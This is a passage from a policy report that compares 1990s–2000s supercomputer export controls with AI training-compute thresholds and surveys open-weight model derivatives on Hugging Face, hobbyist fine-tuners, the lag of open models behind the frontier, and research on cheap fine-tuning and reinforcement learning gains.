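The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. In the last seventeen months covered by the table, it rose nearly sevenfold.

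### Setting a limit that the market will overtake

The 1996 limits were based on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart published it in 1995 as *Building on the Basics*. They argued that a government can't control a computer once it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through many dealers. They estimated that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS had already reached that point and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would by 1997.

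The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence for these figures. The number of units at which a machine became hard to track, for example, could be anything from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, so the machines' availability depended partly on what the United States allowed those companies to sell.

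The higher limits reduced the number of licences from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. They also left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained IBM computers without the required licences, and the IBM subsidiary involved pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Later increases in the limit followed chip companies' product plans. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, but manufacturers expected one of 6,100 MTOPS that autumn and eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, so the government set the limit at 28,000. In 2002 it raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly because of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips reached that speed.

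From 1998 the law required the president to tell Congress what military uses a higher limit would open up and how they would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report discussed 22. Speed was supposed to indicate how dangerous a computer was, but officials were raising the limit based on which computers they thought they could still control. GAO objected again in 2002 and 2006.

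Old limits left in place also caused problems. Certain anti-terrorism controls still used a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386. Elsewhere in the regulations, officials had repeatedly overlooked a figure of 500 MTOPS while raising the main limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced MTOPS, mentions many requests for information from "individuals using personal computers", who didn't know the export regulations but had machines fast enough to make them worry.

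### Clusters of ordinary computers

Even a perfectly chosen limit could have been exceeded, because it applied to each machine separately and people had learned to connect many cheap machines into a cluster that worked on one problem. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a civilian buyer in China was 7,000. GAO printed a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in Bangalore.

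According to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis that GAO cites, connecting the computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30% to their cost. The software was widely available, some of it free, and universities around the world taught people to program such systems. GAO called the export controls ineffective, and Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

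Clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel computers. Staff at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, said a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems also can't be divided into parts that separate machines can work on at the same time. GAO's experts thought controls on individual computers might still work for military problems of that kind.

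Pretraining is similarly hard to divide among computers. Difficulty of this kind kept the export rules effective only for some problems, and how long it did so depended on how fast networks and software improved.

By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to end the controls because he saw no meaningful standard on which to base them, but the 1998 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's provisions.

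### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS, its measure of computer speed. MTOPS included the short, low-precision operations that ordinary processors use for video and sound, which could double a machine's apparent power for scientific work. It also rated a collection of cheap processors much like a specialised vector computer, which applies one operation to a whole list of numbers at once. Officials considered vector computers more important for national security.

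The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors more weight:

APP = 0.9V + 0.3S

V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and S that of its other processors, both in trillions of FLOP per second. The new limit was 0.75. A computer with only vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion FLOP per second, while one with only non-vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.

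The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the new limit took account of Chinese clusters that were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. It aimed the rule at a "controllable class" of expensive, specialised machines and stopped trying to control the rest. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised this limit in turn, after the United States and its partners had agreed on a higher one.

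A year before the 195-MTOPS limit, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and proposed linking them to the progress of technology. GAO later collected several ways to do this, including requiring a licence only for computers fast enough to enter the list of the world's top 500. Such a limit would never go out of date, but a government official objected to a related scheme, based on sales figures, because it had no connection with national security. The same objection applies to the top-500 limit, which would rise every year even though whatever someone could do with last year's 500th fastest computer would be no less dangerous.

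### What carries over to AI

The clustering loophole mostly doesn't apply to training-compute thresholds. Export officials rated each machine at the time of sale, so a buyer could stay below the limit by buying many small machines and clustering them. Training compute is totaled over the whole run, so 10^25 FLOP counts the same on one supercomputer as on thousands of graphics cards.

Upgrades are a closer match for what hobbyists do. A company could ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots, and the rules would rate it as a one-processor machine, even though the buyer could then fill the slots. GAO listed a proposal to rate each computer at the highest performance its owner could reach, much as Heim and Koessler advise testing a base model with later improvements already applied. The proposal had the same weakness, since chips released later might fit the same slots. It is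 unclear how often buyers added processors this way. In 1998 GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines in violation of the rules, and they had none.

Under the export rules, faster processors and better clusters were both reasons to raise the limit, and the only question was how quickly. With AI, a regulator can't respond to all technical progress by changing one number, because cheaper chips bring more developers above a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, while better training methods let models below the threshold do more, which is a reason to lower it.

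The export controls and the AI thresholds also have different aims, so GAO's verdict of "ineffective" on the controls doesn't automatically apply to the thresholds. Export controls were meant to deny foreign governments a capability, and they failed if those governments could get it another way. The EU and California thresholds mainly require developers to test models, report on them and take precautions. Those duties can do some good at the companies they cover even if other people avoid them. But one such precaution, withholding a dangerous ability from the public, is also a form of denial, and it fails if hobbyists can restore that ability on a home computer.

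It is also harder to deny access to model weights than to machines, which a government can at least locate. When American officials learned that a Chinese military institute had a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence, they got it back. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the IBM computers from its weapons laboratory to a commercial centre.

In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which names three conditions for controls on computers to work. Some important problems must need a powerful computer to be solved well, countries of concern must be able to pursue those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. They judged that controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because few applications clearly met all three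 conditions.

The same test gives different results at different stages of an AI model's life. A regulator can find the few organisations that pretrain frontier models, but has very little to control when people fine-tune models at home. If someone can get a dangerous ability from such a model without much more computation, the first condition also fails.

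## Who modifies open-weight models, and which models they start from

Regulators can't watch people fine-tune models at home, but many people who do this publish the results on Hugging Face, where records show what they made and which model they started from. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. By August 2026 there were 2.96 million models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's mid-year figures.

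### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. People who upload a derivative model can tag the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantised copies, which store the model's weights with fewer bits so that they fit on smaller hardware.

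Model family trees give some idea of how often people build on one another's work. Of the 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent, 40,922 also have a grandparent, so about one in five starts from another fine-tune. A further generation back, 10,965 have a great-grandparent, and a few trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

These figures are only a rough guide to how far improvements accumulate. A model in the middle of a chain may be the original company's own tuned version, and one person may have uploaded several versions in a row. On the other hand, many uploaders don't record a parent model. A long chain also doesn't show that the last model is better than the first.

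Laufer and colleagues then compared what uploaders wrote about each parent and its derivatives:

- About 15% of derivatives have a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires people to pass its terms on, but derivatives often carry the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which have no such restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the original licence.
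- Base models tend to list many languages, while derivatives list one or a few, most often English.
- The parent's documentation is about twice as long, and about 30% of derivatives have text that software generated automatically.
- For 23% of derivatives, the listed task differs from the parent's.

The researchers compared the models' descriptions without testing the models, so a derivative listed as English-only may write good Korean. The drift towards English still suggests that fine-tuning for minority languages, which user innovation theory predicts, is a small part of all fine-tuning.

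### What the derivatives are for

FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct descendants in this data. Many people adapt image generators with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The result is a small file that lets the model reproduce a particular character or artistic style.

With language models, much of the work is repackaging. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. Repackaging makes a model available to more people, but it adds nothing to what the model can do, and heavy quantisation makes it slightly worse.

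Counts of derivatives depend heavily on how a derivative is defined. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. One person can upload a dozen quantised copies of the same model, so none of these figures measures the number of people or improvements.

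According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the site's models account for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with under 1 billion parameters make up 83% of downloads, and those above 100 billion make up 1%. One small text-search model was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months.

Download counts are a poor measure of danger, however. One capable user is enough to do damage with a harmful model, so a regulator can't dismiss the unpopular 85.6% for having few downloads.

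### Whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to track 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. For some comparisons they excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because much of that traffic comes from software that loads a model automatically and never uses it.

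Companies' share of downloads fell by almost half, mostly to the benefit of individual accounts:

| Type of account | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual user | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Community group | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| University | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

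The change began in 2022, when thousands of people started publishing LoRA files and other variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion. More recently, groups that convert models for home use have grown quickly. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Merges, which combine the weights of several models, made up only 1.3%.

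The same data show China overtaking the United States. Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads of models created in that last year, and American developers received 15.8%. Hugging Face puts China's share at 41%, which may well be consistent with the 17.1% figure because Longpre and colleagues put individual users and international online groups in separate categories. Those two categories together account for well over half of downloads, and counting only developers with a listed country raises China's share to about 41%.

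### Hobbyists, academics, start-ups and large firms

An account type doesn't show whether anyone was paid for the work, so the table doesn't establish that hobbyists now supply more than companies do. The largest of the three conversion groups, lmstudio-community, prepares models for LM Studio, a company's desktop program. Hugging Face's August report calls Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives, a "community account", but Unsloth is a start-up. A company's employee can also upload work from a personal account.

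Sorting contributors by who pays for their work gives four groups:

- Hobbyists are unpaid and use their own equipment or rent it themselves.
- Academics have a salary or a grant, and often access to data-centre chips. Vicuna-13B, an early chat model built on Meta's Llama, came from a group based at the University of California, Berkeley.
- Start-ups are small companies with investors or customers. Nous Research, which published the DeepHermes 3 models, is one.
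- Large firms include Alibaba and IBM, and also chip makers such as NVIDIA and AMD, each of which released more than 200 open models in the first part of 2026.

Some projects fit more than one of these groups. The reasoning model s1-32B is mostly academic, since it came from Stanford, the University of Washington, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Contextual AI. An AI engineer's weekend project counts as a hobbyist's work, but it is weak evidence about people without that training.

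Every example used to show what amateurs can do needs one of these labels, because people often credit amateurs with work that someone did for a salary. Hobbyists may still be able to repeat work that others did first. They can probably reproduce a university team's result if the team spent $50 on computing and published its method, but probably not if the team needed a cluster.

### Nineteen people who make image models

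For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people, most of whom are hobbyists by this definition. All lived in the United States, had made image-generation models out of personal interest and had released them online. Seventeen had another full-time occupation, among them a hair designer, a physiotherapist, several engineers and four students. The other two were freelancers who built models for paying clients.

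All of them started from an existing model. Ten used ComfyUI, a program in which people connect boxes on a screen instead of writing code.

One student wanted pictures of the hanbok, a traditional Korean costume. Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the image generator, produced Japanese kimonos or something unrelated, so he collected photographs of hanboks, labelled each one and trained the model on them. This is much like the user innovation von Hippel describes.

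Other motives fit the theory less well. Most participants expected other people to use their models and chose subjects by checking what was popular and what nobody had made yet. Five linked legal ownership of their models to a future career or income. Nine worried that imitators would take attention away from them, and six shared their models only with small private groups. These creators were competing for attention, which weakens the usual case for free revealing. Public download figures miss the models that hobbyists share privately.

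The participants wanted legal ownership, credit when others reused their models, and a way to see how people used a model after its release. They also asked for affordable licensed images to train on and clearer marketplace rules. Some wanted to stop harmful uses but had no reliable way to check whether their chosen base model was safe.

Of the 19, 17 relied on other creators for practical help, mostly on the chat service Discord. One valued having about 50 people look for errors in his work. Franke and Shah found that members of sports clubs relied on each other in the same way.

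The interviewees were a small group of volunteers who work with images, so the interviews are better evidence of why people modify open-weight models than of how common each motive is.

### How far the best open models are behind

All these contributors depend on base models, and companies make nearly all the strong ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it.

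The average lag was four months. The gap on the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months is a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. The index also leaves out stronger models that closed laboratories haven't released.

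Open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, had no newer overall estimate, but it gave narrower estimates of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Several of these base models fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Either amount of compute would take one gaming card more than 1,300 years. A hobbyist can therefore start from a model only months behind the frontier even though no one who trained or modified it has crossed the threshold.

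### How far behind a single gaming card is

Most hobbyists can't run the largest of these models. In August 2025, Epoch AI separately estimated that models that fit on one top gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or about 29.8 gibibytes, the binary unit that software uses. Epoch AI allowed 2 gibibytes for general overhead and 6.6 for the model's working memory of the text it is processing. At 4-bit quantisation each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, so the remaining space holds a model of roughly 40 billion parameters. The older RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion.

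Epoch AI then drew a trend line through the best scores of models that fit on a card and another through the best scores overall, and measured the average distance between them in time:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
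| LM Arena, votes by users who compare answers | 12.4 months |

The longest lag is on the measure that depends on people's preferences. This fits Epoch AI's warning that the lag in ordinary use may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. The estimate also assumes short texts. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers needs about 15 gibibytes of working memory, which leaves room only for a much smaller model. People can run bigger models by keeping part of the weights in the computer's main memory, but this is slow.

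These figures are for running a model. Fine-tuning one takes more memory, so the largest model a hobbyist can modify at home is usually smaller than the largest they can run.

### What could widen the gap

The most direct cause would be fewer open-weight releases. Meta's Llama models were once the usual starting point for hobbyists, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's servers. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

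So far other companies have more than filled the gap. The Chinese search company Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, and Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases between mid-June and mid-July 2026. But the supply now depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters start from Chinese models. If all releases stopped, the lag would grow by about a month every month, minus any improvements that modifiers could make on their own.

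Licence terms matter less for hobbyists than for companies. Longpre and colleagues found that more models now require users to accept conditions or share information before downloading. Such terms can deter a company with lawyers and customers, but they probably do little to stop an individual, since many derivatives already carry looser licences than the models they are based on.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. In 2026 the largest Chinese open-weight release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the largest model's weights would fill the memory of about 47 RTX 5090s. Moonshot and several other leading Chinese laboratories publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, and a model of that size is too large for one card. The overall lag could therefore stay at four months while the lag for home users grew.

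Alibaba and Tencent still release models in a full range of sizes, and they have a commercial reason to continue. The market-analysis firm theCUBE Research argues that a model family covering every size is more likely to become a standard, because developers can start with a small local model and move to a large hosted one without switching families.

Hardware has also become more expensive. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025, but in 2026 demand from AI data centres led to a shortage of memory chips that raised prices. Memory limits the size of model a home computer can hold. The shortage doesn't affect cards people already own, but it makes it harder for newcomers to start and for existing hobbyists to keep up as models grow.

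### Abilities that modifiers create and abilities they receive

An impressive ability in a hobbyist's model may have come from the company that trained the base model. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. Seven months later, the company's Qwen3 32B, which is the same size and runs on the same graphics card, scored 67%. A hobbyist who switched models gained 20 percentage points without training anything.

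Nearly all of the 44 models on Epoch AI's list of leading models that fit on a gaming graphics card come from large firms or start-ups. The rest come from universities and research institutes, and none is from a hobbyist. The list covers only models with published scores on general tests, so it would miss a hobbyist's model that was excellent at one unusual task, such as drawing hanboks.

Measuring how much a modifier added to a base model requires running the original and modified versions on the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts, and comparing their scores. A higher score can mean that fine-tuning taught the model something new or that it brought out an ability the base model already had but rarely showed. That distinction may not matter for misuse, since people can use a suppressed ability they restored just as well as one they created.

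## How much capability fine-tuning adds

Researchers have measured the gains from fine-tuning mostly in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Some gains are very large. In 2025 a team at Weibo, a Chinese social media company, spent $7,800 training a small model and raised its score on a mathematics contest from 4.3% to 74.4%. The same model stayed 20 to 40 points behind the leading models on science questions that depend more on knowledge.

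### What goes in and what changes

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with a good answer. For every token of the answer, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives that token a higher probability. It minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the answer's t-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. The result is a set of weights the same size as the original.

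Changing every weight takes a lot of memory. Besides the weights, the usual algorithm stores each weight's gradient (the direction in which to change it), a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square. At two bytes per number, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

LoRA avoids most of this. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it:

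W' = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank, or inner dimension, is 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trained values, compared with 16.8 million values in W. The product BA is the same size as W, so it can change every entry, but only in the patterns that 16 columns and 16 rows can produce. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the algorithm has to store its extra numbers only for A and B. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported that the method trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters on GPT-3 than full fine-tuning and used a third of the memory.

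LoRA saves less computation than memory, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. It does skip calculating changes to the frozen weights, which is about a third of the total computation. The earlier figure for tuning 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP or 80 minutes on one card, is therefore an upper limit, and LoRA takes a little under an hour.

Reinforcement learning needs no answers to copy, only questions and a way to check the results. The model writes several attempts at each question, and a program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

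A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the mark for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average mark and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. It can change all the model's weights or only a LoRA adapter.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

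### What small budgets have bought

Many of these experiments use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. It has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check.

For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini to write out the reasoning for each. They kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $12 at the rental price used earlier. Even if each chip had run at its peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the fine-tuning would have used 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/4,000 of the EU's lowest threshold.

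The choice of examples mattered. Picking 1,000 at random, or only the longest ones, gave AIME scores around 30% lower on average, while using all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement. By the team's grading, only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct. The model apparently learned how to work through a problem at length more than it learned mathematics.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on 817 problems. They selected these from tens of millions of candidates, using strong models to discard the easy ones. When they instead trained the base model on 100,000 ordinary solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

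Other groups tried cheap reinforcement learning. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* describes a Berkeley team that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle. The model began to search for solutions and check its own work. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) introduced the Open-RS models, trained for about $42 on four data-centre GPUs. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) combined reinforcement learning with LoRA on two GPUs. Repeating the best run would cost $9, although all the experiments together cost $526.

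The Weibo model, VibeThinker-1.5B, is the strongest of this early group. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (*Tiny Model, Big Logic*, 2025) first fine-tuned it on worked answers, saving copies during training. They kept the copies that found the most solutions over several attempts and averaged their weights. They then used reinforcement learning, focusing on problems the model got right about half the time. The training took 3,900 chip-hours, or at most about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a seventh of the EU's lowest threshold.

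The table gives scores on AIME 2024.

| Model | Base model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 worked answers, about $12 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 worked answers | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Tina | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning with LoRA, $9 | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Worked answers, then reinforcement learning, $7,800 | 6.7% | 80.3% |

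For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a model over 400 times larger than VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 79.8%.

Hobbyists ran none of these projects. Weibo is a large firm, and the other teams were mostly academic. But several of the teams published their data and code along with their weights, and some hobbyists could afford $9 or even $7,800. A hobbyist who repeats the work doesn't have to pay for the original team's failed experiments.

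### What the 2026 results added

Weibo's next model was stronger. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, built from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, matching the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. The paper's comparison tables leave out the base model, so they don't show how much the training added. The model also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at programming problems from contests held in April and May 2026, which are problems it is very unlikely to have memorised. At 4-bit quantisation, its weights take up less than two gigabytes, so it fits easily on a cheap gaming card.

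Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), at Meta and two universities, looked for the smallest fine-tuning change that works. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, they shrank LoRA until it trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Training those numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. The model's average score on six mathematics tests of varying difficulty rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised that average to 55.2%.

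Twenty-six bytes can't store much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K. They attribute this to the model trying to copy the many irrelevant details in a worked answer, whereas a mark of right or wrong carries little information but all of it is useful.

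*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found something similar with a larger LoRA, of rank 32. Its method matched or beat reinforcement learning on the same base models, at much lower cost. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning selects among abilities the model already has.

### New ability or better reliability

That conclusion is one side of a long dispute over whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or only brings out ones the base model rarely showed. To find out, researchers give the model many attempts. A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has probability p of success, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

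1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance p of solving a problem on each attempt is 1%, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises p to 50% therefore raises pass@1 from 1% to 50%, but pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within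 256 attempts fell.

Some correct answers could be lucky, since 256 random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had reached the answer at least once by valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

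Later work has repeated the result. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites an experiment in which Karan and Du matched the gains from reinforcement learning without any training, by sampling more cleverly from the base model. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that modest fine-tuning meant to favour the model's most likely answers also increased pass@k, so concentrating on those answers doesn't have to reduce the range of problems the model can solve.

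The main challenge to Yue and colleagues' findings came from longer training, whose effect they had left as an open question. Cai and colleagues cite research in which prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. The model's starting point may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had not finished pretraining, and raised both pass@1 and pass@32, though 32 attempts is a weaker test than 256. Its explanation is that most other experiments start from models that have already learned from worked solutions to the same questions, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to discover.

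Cai and colleagues measured five base models' pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed the average by −0.5 points, in line with the earlier results, but their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Those few solutions were enough for the model to get some attempts right, so the algorithm had successes to reinforce. This is good evidence that models can go beyond what they could do before, but the new material came from the stronger model.

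The two sides may also be counting different things as new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the individual steps of a long problem reliable. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, 36% of attempts succeed. The model can now solve problems that the original almost never solved, even though it has learned no new steps.

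As of late 2026, there is fairly strong evidence that a short, cheap run of reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The best evidence for new abilities comes from cases with longer training, a different starting point or help from a stronger model.

For regulation, greater reliability can matter as much as new ability. A programmer who can test code in seconds could already sample a base model 256 times and keep the answer that works. Someone who needs a week in a laboratory to test each answer can't do that, so raising the success rate from 1% to 50% makes a useless model useful. The sharpening results help developers, who can look for rare abilities before release by sampling many times. That would catch an ability with a 1% success rate but not one that appears once in a million attempts.

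### Gains expressed as training compute

Heim and Koessler's estimate that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare very different improvements, including better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning on generated data. Their common measure was the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If P(C) is the normal score of a model trained with compute C, and an improvement raises that score to P*(C), the gain g satisfies

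P(gC) = P*(C)

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On this measure, a fivefold gain would make it perform like a model trained with 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The idea is still useful, but the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the techniques they surveyed date from 2023 or earlier. Developers now build many of these improvements into their models before release, so a hobbyist can't add the same gain again. The gain also depends on the task, so no single multiplier describes what VibeThinker-1.5B's training achieved. The model matches DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 but scores 46.7% to DeepSeek-R1's 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

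### Learning from a stronger model

Much of the progress in small models comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The s1 project did this with Gemini, and LIMO did it partly with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had used distillation to make Tina's base model.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already spent the compute needed to find the solutions. A model that learns by trial and error learns nothing from a problem until one of its attempts succeeds, but a model with a teacher can train on a complete solution immediately. The student also needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights.

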